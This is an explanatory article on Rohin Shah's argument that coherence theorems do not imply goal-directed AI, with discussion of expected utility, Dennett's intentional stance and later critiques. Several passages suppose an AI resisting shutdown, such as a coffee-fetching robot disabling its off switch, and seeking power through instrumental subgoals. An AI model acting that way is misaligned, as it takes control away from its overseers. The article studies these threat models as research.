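# Rohin Shah on goal-directed behavior, coherence arguments and the intentional stance

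## Shah's posts and the argument that wrong goals make AI dangerous

In AI safety research, goal-directed behavior is behavior that an observer can predict in new situations by asking what would best achieve some goal. Many early writers on the dangers of advanced AI assumed that a very intelligent system would behave this way, and worried about what would happen if its goal were wrong. In December 2018 and January 2019, Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned that assumption in four posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people want. Shah agreed that a powerful AI with a wrong goal would be dangerous, but he did not think anyone had shown from the mathematics of rational choice that a powerful AI must have a goal.

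Shah began his doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic generation of computer programs, and moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the start of his fourth year, according to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*. He also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of work in the field. His research dealt with how a machine might work out what people want. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019) announced two articles on a paper about inferring preferences from the state of the world.

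The four posts make up the second chapter of *Value Learning*, a sequence that Shah assembled from his own writing and other people's to examine whether ambitious value learning could work. In this approach to alignment, researchers would infer from human behavior a complete scoring of how good every outcome is, and an AI would then maximize the score. Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, a notice for a Cambridge reading group, called this the traditional research agenda of AI safety, and almost the only option for anyone who thinks of AI as pursuing long-term goals. Shah gathered serious obstacles to it in the first chapter. Even a full record of what a person would do in every situation does not settle what the person values. Someone who loses at chess may want to lose or may just play badly, and researchers can't tell which without assuming something about how behavior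 relates to preferences. So in the second chapter Shah asked why an AI should need such a scoring at all.

Shah opened the series in early December 2018 with *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, which links the idea of pursuing a goal to predicting behavior in unfamiliar circumstances. *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*) followed within days. It makes the central claim that no theorem about rational choice lets anyone infer goals from intelligence alone. *Will humans build goal-directed agents?*, published on 5 January 2019, discusses the practical reasons, many of them economic, why people may build such systems anyway. The last post, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, appeared on 7 January and sketches kinds of AI that might do useful work without optimizing for one goal over the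 long term. In it, Shah also says he entered the field believing that the whole problem was to give an AI the right utility function. He thought writers on AI risk seldom stated the assumption behind that belief, which made it harder for readers to notice and question.

### The Misspecified Goal argument

Shah gave the name Misspecified Goal argument to one broad case for worrying about AI. He put it in a single sentence, which breaks up into these premises:

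1. Very intelligent AI systems will have goals.
2. They will be able to make long-term plans to achieve those goals.
3. If the goals are even slightly wrong, a system that plans this well will become "adversarial and work against us."

Adding the premise that people will probably get the goals at least slightly wrong gives an argument that very intelligent AI is dangerous by default. In his sentence, Shah explicitly describes the planning and the conflict with humans, but he only implies, with the words "their goals," that the systems have goals at all. He went on to examine that assumption.

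In his later talk, Shah used the heights of basketball players to explain why a slight error in a goal could matter so much. American men average about five feet ten inches, but very few basketball players are that short, because teams select for height and strong selection produces extremes. A capable planner similarly selects the plan that scores highest on its goal. If the goal leaves out something people care about, nothing in the selection protects it, and the top-scoring plan may well sacrifice it for a small gain in something the goal includes.

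That explains bad results, but not why an AI would act as an adversary. The explanation depends on convergent instrumental subgoals, which are things useful for almost any long-term goal, such as acquiring resources or staying switched on. Shah quotes a line well known in the field, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it succeeds 95 percent of the time if nobody interferes. If there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, its chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. Disabling the switch first would bring the figure back to 95 percent. Nobody gave the robot a wish to survive, and fetching coffee is a harmless goal, but a planner that picks the action most likely to produce coffee will disable the switch and so take control away from the robot's owner.

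The prediction depends entirely on the robot having a goal. A second robot that carries out a fixed list of movements which happen to end with coffee on the desk would be just as useful on an ordinary morning. But there is no reason to expect it to guard its switch, since it does not choose its movements for the sake of the coffee. Steve Omohundro, whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* is the standard source on these subgoals, also began from systems with goals. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that he made having goals part of the definition of an artificial intelligence.

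In a comment on the first post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent commenter on the forum, asked whom Shah was arguing against and whether he had a citation. Shah replied that he had looked briefly and found none, but that he had been in many conversations where the other person seemed to believe the argument. He assumed by default that it was the main reason for concern among people who shared the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization known for its warnings about advanced AI, but did not work there. He was unsure about MIRI's employees. The Misspecified Goal argument is therefore Shah's reconstruction of a view he kept encountering, not any one author's considered statement. In the same reply, he said that he accepts the argument for an AI that has goals but disputes the claim that a very intelligent AI must have them.

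### Utility functions and coherence arguments

The usual support for that claim comes from the theory of rational choice. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Say that an agent gives 10 to getting an apple, 6 to a banana and 0 to a cherry. Between sure things it simply takes the fruit with the highest number. When outcomes are uncertain, it can weight each number by its probability and add up the results:

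EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

Here each p is the probability of an outcome x, u(x) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum is the expected utility. A coin toss between an apple and a cherry has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent prefers the banana. If the chance of the apple rises to 70 percent, the expected utility of the gamble is 7, and the agent takes it. An expected utility maximizer is an agent whose choices always have the highest expected utility for some utility function.

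It is fair to ask where a number like 6 comes from. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered this in the 1940s with what people now call the VNM theorem. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
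- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two others does not change which of them the agent prefers.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The continuity axiom gives a way to find the numbers. If the apple is set at 10 and the cherry at 0, the banana's number comes from the gamble between them that the agent finds exactly as good as a sure banana. If that gamble gives a 60 percent chance of the apple, the banana gets 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent's preferences can fit a utility function even if the agent never does this arithmetic or stores any numbers.

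Coherence arguments are meant to show why an agent should obey the axioms. According to these arguments, an agent whose choices do not fit expected utility maximization will follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse by the agent's own preferences and does strictly better in at least one situation.

The standard illustration is the money pump. In it, an agent prefers bananas to apples, cherries to bananas, and apples to cherries, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and a dollar. A trader offers it a banana for the apple and a cent, then a cherry for the banana and a cent, then an apple for the cherry and a cent. The agent accepts all three trades and ends up with an apple and 97 cents, three cents less than if it had refused them all. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money.

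No utility function fits this agent. The banana would need a higher number than the apple, the cherry a higher number than the banana, and the apple a higher number than the cherry, so the apple would need a higher number than itself. Conversely, an agent that ranks the fruits by any fixed set of numbers will stop trading once it holds its favorite. (The pump does assume an agent that takes each offer as it comes. One that saw the whole round in advance might turn down the first trade.)

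A similar trick, the Dutch book, exploits inconsistent beliefs. If an agent thinks tomorrow has a 60 percent chance of rain and a 60 percent chance of staying dry, it will consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and also for one that pays a dollar if it stays dry. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and collects $1, whatever the weather.

### From superintelligence to danger

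Put together with an assumption about superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, these results yield the inference that Shah attacks:

1. A superintelligent AI will look coherent to people. If they could spot a way to exploit it, it could spot the same flaw and fix it.
2. An agent that is coherent in this sense is an expected utility maximizer.
3. An expected utility maximizer is goal-directed.
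4. A goal-directed superintelligence is dangerous if its goal is even slightly wrong.

Shah adds that the AI may leave some flaws alone because they are not worth the trouble of fixing, in which case the argument is only that people will find no flaw they can exploit. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) gives a blunter version, in which powerful AI systems will not let anyone steal their resources and so, by the Dutch book theorems, must maximize expected utility. Shah is not the only one who thinks people reason this way. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) disagreed with his conclusion but reconstructed the old argument in much the same way, beginning with the idea that whatever you care about, you do best to give it consistent numerical values and maximize the expected total.

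The inference also explains the appeal of ambitious value learning. If every superintelligence must, as a matter of mathematics, maximize expected utility, then designers can influence only its utility function, and AI safety consists entirely of choosing the right one. Shah objects to the step from expected utility maximizer to goal-directed agent. Without that step, the argument from coherence to danger fails, and designers may be able to work on more than the utility function.

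In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah distinguishes two claims. The first is that knowing an agent is intelligent is enough to infer that it is goal-directed. The second is that humans are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents. A person could reject the first and still expect nearly every powerful AI to pursue goals, just as most cars have four wheels though physics doesn't require it. If intelligence mathematically implies goals, the only protection is to get the goal right. But if AI systems have goals because of decisions made by engineers and companies, somebody might design a system that does the same work without goals and persuade others to build that instead.

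Wei Dai's comment on the first post relies only on the second claim. Dai argues that some humans pursue goals at least some of the time, and that it is probably possible to create artificial agents that are better at achieving goals than humans are. Some people will find it very tempting to build such agents to serve their own ends, and the most obvious way for everyone else to compete with these agents, or defend against them, is to build more of them. If nobody has learned by then how to specify the goals correctly, or found some other way to stop the agents, the agents will steer the future toward the wrong goals, perhaps catastrophically. This argument relies on human ambition and rivalry, instead of the theorem about rational agents used in the older coherence argument.

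Shah thought the argument was good and deferred most of his answer to the January post on what humans will build. His short reply was that the argument leaves a broader range of solutions than just working out how to align a goal-directed AI. That seems right, since people's incentives, unlike a theorem, can change. But the rivalry in Dai's version narrows the range. Anyone who fears a competitor's goal-directed agent will want a substitute that can compete with it, and in December 2018 Shah had not yet said what that might be.

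## What Shah means by goal-directed behavior, and how it compares with Dennett's intentional stance

Shah's first post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, uses two programs that play tic-tac-toe to explain what he means by a goal. One uses the minimax algorithm. It reads the rules, follows every possible line of play to the end, and chooses the move with the best result against an opponent who plays perfectly. The other looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position. If the table lists the moves that minimax would choose, the two programs play identically.

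Shah then reverses the winning condition, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. Suppose X holds the top-left and top-middle squares and O holds the middle-left and center squares, with X to move. Both programs would play the top-right corner and win under the normal rules, but that move loses at once under the reversed rules. The minimax program works through the new game and avoids the corner, because a move such as bottom left guarantees at least a draw, while the table program still plays top right.

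An observer who assumed that both programs were trying to win would have predicted every move correctly until the rules changed. After the change, that assumption still predicts the minimax program's moves but not the table's. Shah bases his criterion for goal-directed behavior on this difference. The goal must still predict what the agent does when circumstances change.

The choice of goal matters here. If a programmer had written the old winning condition into the minimax program, it would keep building rows of three after the change. "Win the game" would no longer predict its moves, but "get three in a row" would. The two goals give the same predictions in every ordinary game, so an observer could not have worked out from past games which one to use.

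### Search, strange goals and power

A simpler definition is that an agent is goal-directed if it searches over possible actions and picks the one that scores best on some measure. Shah thinks this fits most cases but excludes some goal-directed agents and includes some that aren't. Many humans are goal-directed, but their brains have no built-in goal that they consult when choosing what to do. And a program could search through its actions for one whose name starts with the letter A, which nobody would call pursuing a goal.

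Shah therefore has to limit what counts as a goal. He includes human well-being and excludes both "choose actions starting with A" and "follow this particular policy." A policy fully specifies what an agent does after every possible history, so if following one counted as a goal, the lookup table would have the goal of doing what it lists. Shah admitted that he had no theory of where the line falls. The rule about the letter A is clearly a poor candidate. If someone renames "advance" as "move forward," the program chooses differently although nothing in the world has changed, and an observer can't use the rule to predict what the program will bring about. But excluding every goal that concerns an agent's own actions would be too strict, since a person can be determined never to lie.

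Shah also considered whether gaining power and resources might define a goal-directed agent. He treats it as a consequence of goal-directedness, because power helps with a wide variety of goals and so does not characterize the pursuit of any particular one. We can predict the minimax program's moves in tic-tac-toe by assuming it is "trying to win", even though there is no power to gain in the game. The distinction also matters for the Misspecified Goal argument, which is supposed to show that a system with a wrong goal will seek power. The argument would be circular if the definition of goal-directedness included seeking power.

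### Prediction or ignorance

A goal can be the best way to predict a system for two different reasons. The system may behave in such a way that asking what would achieve the goal gives accurate and precise predictions, even in new situations. Or observers may know so little about how the system works that a goal is the best model they have, even if it is a poor one.

Shah suspects that people often call something intelligent because they don't know how it works. Before anyone knew about natural selection, the complexity of living things seemed to require a designer. The theory of evolution explained that complexity without a designer and gave more detailed predictions, such as how long evolutionary changes should take. Similarly, a person who can instantly name the weekday of any date seems less brilliant after explaining the trick.

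The Misspecified Goal argument is much weaker if people use a goal-based model of an AI only because they lack a better one. The argument predicts what the AI will do when people try to switch it off, or when it could take control. Nobody has observed it in those situations, so people would have little reason to trust the model's predictions about them. Shah says the argument would then amount to assuming that an intelligent system will accumulate power because people don't know what else it would do. An intelligent system that doesn't accumulate power is possible in principle, and not knowing what a system will do is a reason to be less certain about extreme scenarios.

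### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had approached similar questions decades earlier, when he asked what it takes to have beliefs and desires. Shah's 2018 post does not name Dennett, but later writers drew the link. For example, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* describes most discussion of goal-directedness as, roughly, "using the intentional stance to predict behavior."

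Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out three strategies for predicting what something will do:

- The physical stance uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. A cook takes it when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In principle it always works, but for complicated systems it is rarely practical.
- The design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, only physics will help.
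- The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes.

The intentional stance is worth taking when the other two stances are impractical and it yields predictions that the observer could not otherwise make. A chess player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so assuming that the player wants to win rules out most of the others. One could also say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because this correctly predicts that it won't move, but everyone already knew that.

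Dennett denies that this makes having beliefs depend on how clever the observer is. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. A woman on the telephone hears that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away, and cannot see how the human did it. Dennett concludes that the Martians would be missing a real pattern in human behavior, and that whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact, even though observers are free to take it or not.

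For Dennett, a system still has goals after we understand how it works, although Shah's remarks about ignorance might suggest otherwise. Shah's distinction still stands, because the intentional stance can work well or badly. Dennett grants that nobody is perfectly rational, and that when people deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

The two accounts treat a thermostat in much the same way. Dennett allows an observer to say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, though little ties those beliefs to heat, since the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He sees only differences of degree between a thermostat and a person. On Shah's criterion, an observer who assumes that the thermostat has the goal of a warm room can correctly predict that the boiler will run longer if someone opens a window.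 An observer who extends that assumption further will wrongly predict that the thermostat will try to stop someone who reaches for the plug.

The two accounts differ on the lookup table. In ordinary games, the assumption that the table wants to win predicts every move, and it is useful to anyone who hasn't memorized the table. Dennett requires predictions to be reliable and plentiful but doesn't require them to hold in new situations, so he has grounds to count the table as a simple intentional system. Shah's criterion rules it out because the predictions fail when the rules change. Both accounts exclude another of Shah's examples, a robot that only twitches. As with the lectern, an observer gains nothing by saying that the robot is doing what it wants.

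### Goals as the best explanation

Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, defined goal-directedness entirely by the gain in prediction. He agreed with Shah that everything maximizes some utility function, but proposed that a system seems goal-directed to an observer when modeling it as an expected utility maximizer is the observer's best way of predicting it. The best way can be the one that takes the least computation. For example, one could work out a chess program's next move by hand from its code, but it is quicker to ask which move would win. The best way can also be the one with the shortest program. A program that predicts the twitching robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly is shorter than one that simulates the world and finds the twitching that maximizes some utility function, and it predicts just as well.

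Shah replied that this was close to what he had suggested in his first post, and compatible with his argument, since he wanted people to base their worries about AI on goal-directedness instead of utility maximization. But he thought that, as an argument for AI risk, it would also apply to laptops. Many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, so by the same argument they should worry that it will take over the world. One reply in the thread was that the definition should cover mice too, and nobody thinks mice are dangerous. On this view, a system becomes more dangerous as the optimizer in the best model of it becomes more powerful. That explains why the laptop isn't a threat, but it doesn't show that the best model of a future AI will be a powerful optimizer. Fernandez believed that most systems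 more intelligent than their observers are best modeled that way, but left the argument for another post.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already given a similar idea a mathematical form, starting from Dennett. They describe a "device" by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it optimizes. An observer watches a system act and asks how probable its actions would be if it were a device, averaged over many possible devices (call this D), and how probable if it were an agent, averaged over possible agents (call this A). If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

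P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)

They tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Their devices choose each move from the last move and the contents of the cell in front, which allows more than 100 trillion different rules. Their agents head for one of the balloons by the best route, with some rate of error. The odds in this table follow from the probabilities they report:

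| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | More than 30 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

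The slow trip to the blue balloon counts as the behavior of an agent because the balloon is hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there.

These results fit intuition, but they depend on which goals the observer allows. In another test, the triangle seems to head for one balloon and then turns toward the green one. The agent explanation does much better than the device explanation if agents can change goals, but worse if they can't. Similarly, someone might say that the triangle following the walls wants to avoid them, but the test allowed only the four balloons as goals.

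The method also explains paths that the triangle has already taken, whereas Shah's criterion concerns new situations. The difference matters because the simplest explanation of past behavior can fail to predict new behavior. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short, so there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it. But if someone reversed the rules of Go, the network would presumably keep playing as before, like Shah's table.

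### What the definition leaves out about risk

Shah made the same complaint in 2021 about a draft review of the literature on goal-directedness. The draft recommended judging goal-based explanations by how much they improve prediction. Shah thought this was a reasonable account of what people mean by goals, but he doubted that it could be used to conclude much about AI risk, which was his reason for wanting a definition. The reviewers answered that systems people can explain by goals behave in ways that match human intuition, so scenarios about such systems deserve more credence. That answer helps with judging a scenario about a goal-directed AI, but it gives no reason to expect such an AI.

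The fullest exchange followed a post about Dennett later that year, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. In it, jbkjr (2021) argued that asking whether an AI "really" is an agent is confused, and that people should ask how well the intentional stance predicts its behavior. Shah mostly agreed, but said that anyone who accepts this should conclude "I guess AI risk wasn't actually about agency." The case for risk is that an AI will do something new once people deploy it, and that this will lead to human extinction. The intentional stance may fit everything anyone has seen the AI do, but none of that involved extinction. Shah thought that any reason to expect the stance to keep working there had to come from somewhere else, such as how the system works inside, trends in experiments, or the kinds of solution that training tends to favor.

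jbkjr replied that one can require the intentional model to hold up in unfamiliar situations. Explaining why it would do so takes further assumptions about the system's workings, but these add to the intentional stance and don't replace it as the basis of what people mean by "agent." Shah agreed with all of this. The two were really answering different questions, one about what the word means and the other about what evidence the case for risk needs.

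Shah later turned his demand into a general test in *Definitions of "objective" should be Probable and Predictive* (2023). Under a good definition, future AI systems are likely to have objectives, and knowing a system's objective lets people predict what it will do in new situations. He did not know of a definition that met both conditions, and his own 2018 criterion doesn't. It meets the second, because a system counts as goal-directed only if people can predict what it will do in new situations, but for the same reason it can't show that future systems will be goal-directed.

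### Goals taken from another agent

In a note added to his first post, Shah said that an agent which shows goal-directed behavior only because it is looking at some other agent is not goal-directed itself. By this standard, an assistant that does whatever Alice wants is not goal-directed, even though it fetches coffee when she wants coffee and stops if she changes her mind. Shah's claim has some merit. Chris Leong made a similar point in the discussion of jbkjr's post, using the example of a metal ball that seems to pursue a goal because a magnet is moving it.

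But Shah's exclusion does not follow from his criterion. Anyone who knows what Alice wants can predict the assistant's behavior in new situations by asking what would best achieve what she wants. Unlike the ball, which is merely pulled along, the assistant may have to find its own way to the coffee. Shah later gave up the exclusion, writing in a comment that he would no longer call such an agent "not goal-directed," though he still thought the distinction important. The distinction matters for safety because an assistant that follows Alice's wishes has a reason to let her switch it off, which the coffee robot lacks. But if the assistant is wrong about what she wants, it is a planner with a slightly wrong goal, and the Misspecified Goal argument applies to it again.

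### Goals inside the system

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had mentored jbkjr's work, preferred to look for goals inside the agent. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he argued that an agent's goals are best described using the concepts it has, whether these concern outcomes in the world, rules of conduct or its own thinking. On this view, the person determined never to lie can count as having a goal. Such concepts also offer the kind of evidence Shah asked for, since a concept that guides an agent's choices now may continue to guide them in new situations. But these concepts are hard to find, and it is hard even to say precisely what a concept is.

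In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reject both approaches as objective measures. They begin with a formal measure from 2024 that is close to Shah's criterion. Under this measure, a system is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimizes that function predicts its behavior well. The standard example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that doesn't. Even when the mouse runs to the cheese, it may want this particular piece or any cheese, now or later, or only to stop being hungry. Adding a second mouse whose choices affect the first one's quickly makes the calculation unmanageable.

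Some of this can be fixed. A 2025 paper by Tom Everitt, Shah and colleagues proposes measuring what an AI system can do in controlled conditions, then checking how fully it uses those abilities on a task. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this could in theory distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that has the goal but can't reach it. The method would not show which goal a system has, such as which cheese the mouse wants.

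They argue against looking inside a system for its goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, and an animal may reach a goal without representing it. They cite research on mice whose brains seem to keep track of progress through a task. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks and tested whether a second program could tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Ngo, because the networks only sorted data points into classes. They had no environment to act in and probably nothing that Ngo would call a concept.

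Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show only how well a system fits an observer's model of it, and they recommend observing agents' behavior in realistic simulations. They say that Dennett's approach means giving up on objective measurement. But Dennett meant his Martian example to refute the conclusion he described as "in the eye of the beholder." How well a model predicts a system depends on both the model and the system, but researchers can still be right or wrong about it.

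The vagueness of goals is the stronger objection, though it matters less for some predictions. A robot that wants coffee and one that wants only espresso have the same reason to prevent people from switching them off. But a robot that wants coffee this morning and one that wants a lifetime's supply may act the same way all morning, even though only the second has much reason to acquire resources.

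## Why coherence arguments do not entail goals

An agent can maximize expected utility without having a goal in Shah's sense. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he proves this by taking an agent's policy and building a utility function to match it. The function gives a score to each action a, depending on the history h that came before it:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

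The agent's total utility is the sum of these scores. Suppose a robot runs for three steps, and its policy is to twitch left, then right, then left, whatever has happened so far.

| What the robot does | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Left, left, left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, left, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot scores 1 at each step for following its policy, whatever happens by chance. No step can score more than 1, so no other policy can score higher than the robot's own. The same construction works for any policy.

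Shah noted that other researchers had published this construction before. One of them pointed out in the comments that it needs a fix if the agent can stop running early. Suppose the policy is to switch off at step one. An agent that obeys gets a utility of 1 and then nothing, since it takes no more actions. If it instead disobeys once, stays on, and then follows the policy's instructions for an agent that is still running, it gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the policy does not maximize U. The fix is to keep utility at 0 forever after any deviation, so that disobeying gives 0 and obeying still gives 1. Shah replied that he had been assuming an agent that never stops, for which both versions work. The version without the fix shows how easily a utility function can accidentally give an agent a reason to survive. It gives utility only while the agent is running, so an agent that set out to maximize it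 would avoid switching off.

### Three agents that maximize utility

Shah applies the result to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with "A," and an agent that follows a policy made by picking a random action for every possible history. Each maximizes its policy-matching utility function, but none is goal-directed on Shah's account. Nobody can exploit them with a money pump, since it is hard to say that they prefer anything.

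One commenter worried that a twitching robot might try to gain control of resources, since it could no longer twitch if it broke down. Shah agreed that a superintelligence trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat. But his robot is a random number generator wired to some motors. If it breaks, it must have been maximizing a utility function that favored breaking at that exact moment. The function describes the robot's behavior and plays no part in producing it. Shah does expect that an agent that stores a utility function and works out how to maximize it will usually have goals. Such a function has to be fairly simple, and he thinks simple utility functions are especially likely to lead to goal-directed behavior.

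None of the three agents seems intelligent, but Shah thinks they could be. A machine might predict very accurately how the world would respond to each of its actions and still do nothing but twitch. He fully agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about people, or about whatever process produces agents, and the argument he is attacking was supposed to work without such facts. If someone defines intelligence to include having goals, Shah would ask whether people need to build anything intelligent in that sense, since other systems might be as useful and less risky.

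### What the VNM theorem adds

The VNM theorem's axioms do not rule out such agents in a deterministic world, where each action has one certain result. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, and without those they require little more than that the agent's ranking of outcomes be transitive. If an outcome is a whole history, an observer sees the agent bring about only one, and can always rank that history above the ones the agent passed up.

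In a later comment, Shah described the theorem as a way to write down choices compactly. With ten outcomes, there are 45 pairs to choose between. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes records them all. Allowing lotteries makes the number of possible choices infinite, but ten numbers are still enough to describe the choices of an agent that obeys the axioms. The theorem doesn't restrict which outcome gets which number, and the danger from an AI depends on that assignment. Shah added that an AI that can predict everything with certainty ought to be at least as dangerous as one that has to gamble. Yet we can learn almost nothing about that AI from the theorem except that its preferences are transitive, which nobody would take as evidence of a threat to humanity.

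Convergent instrumental subgoals do not follow from expected utility maximization either. Omohundro argues from having goals to maximizing utility, which does not show that every utility maximizer has goals. A formal version of the argument by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumes that extra resources would let the agent reach a higher utility. The twitching robot already has the highest possible utility, so extra resources would not increase it.

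Shah makes a similar point about utility functions that are slightly wrong. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but someone accidentally gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The worst this mistake can lead to is a sore toe. The usual fear concerns functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Shah says these are a very particular kind of utility function and all lead to goal-directed behavior. He would therefore restate the warning about slightly wrong utility functions as a warning about slightly wrong goals. This is the Misspecified Goal argument, which still needs a reason to think the AI has goals.

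### Histories and world states

The proof works because utility can depend on whole histories, including the agent's own actions. One could instead require utility to depend only on world states. Richard Ngo considered both options in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The paper examines a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that people should expect sufficiently optimized agents to appear coherent to them.

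Ngo gives the example of a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveler cares only about location and money, the trip wasted $150 and the preferences behind it are circular, but a traveler who cares about whole histories may like round trips. Yudkowsky used a case like this as an example of incoherence, so Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky must have meant preferences over world states.

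But preferences over world states leave out some things people want. Someone may hope to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether this has happened, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a whole song, and who would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Rules of conduct, such as keeping promises, also concern how a result comes about.

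Preferences over world states don't reliably rule out behavior either. An agent can do anything without being incoherent if it is indifferent between all states or has strange enough beliefs about the world. And the traveler never returns to the same state, because they are older and remember the trip. To call the round trip incoherent, an observer has to decide that these differences don't count. Ngo thought this decision reasonable but said that no theorem supports it. He preferred Shah's notion of goal-directedness, which is openly subjective and allows for all the goals people have. He later lost confidence that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the post's overall argument.

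Wei Dai suggested a partial compromise. Two histories could count as the same outcome unless some process that shapes agents, such as evolution or a company training an AI, is likely to favor one over the other. Such processes wouldn't favor one random sequence of robot twitches over another, so this would rule out the policy-matching utility function. The claim that optimized agents look coherent would then no longer be empty. Ngo replied that the claim now depends on what those processes favor, and that coherence arguments add little once we know that. He is right that the argument would rest mainly on facts about training and selection. The same is true of a 2026 objection that reinforcement learning would train an AI out of preferring to go in circles.

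*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows that whether a utility function fits an agent's behavior depends on what utility is assigned to. Suppose an agent can move between any two of three rooms at each step but always stays where it is, and utility depends only on the room it ends up in. For staying in room A to be optimal, A must be at least as good as the other two. The same holds for B and C, so the only utility functions that fit this agent rank all three rooms equally. If utility can also depend on the steps along the way, every policy has a utility function that fits it, as in Shah's proof.

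A commenter asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to care about final states. The reply was that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must, in a fairly strong sense, maximize utility over things distant in space or time. That seems right, but planning to bring about distant results is already most of what people mean by pursuing a goal.

AI safety researcher John Wentworth called the claim that all behavior maximizes expected utility "wildly misleading." He argued that coherence theorems have content once someone specifies which resources matter and how the agent would behave in other circumstances. Even a bacterium swimming in search of food has to use limited energy efficiently, so the theorems make predictions about it that would be informative even if they were wrong. Shah agreed that the theorems often say something about a particular system, but he was criticizing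 the abstract argument, in which we know only that an AI is intelligent. He also granted that expected utility maximization isn't vacuous when counterfactual behavior is known, but said that this might at most lead him to retitle the post as a claim about AI risk. He may have conceded too much, because the policy-matching utility function already covers what the agent would do after every possible history. More information about the agent's behavior therefore can't rule the function out. Ruling it out requires a limit on what utility may depend on.

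*Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, still cites coherence theorems as one reason to expect agents to behave as if they maximize expected utility. It defines utility over whole trajectories, which are the same as histories, so by Shah's proof any policy fits this description. The overview also suggests that competition may select for agents that act like maximizers of some objective, which is an empirical claim of a kind Shah's argument does not rule out.

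### Most reward functions

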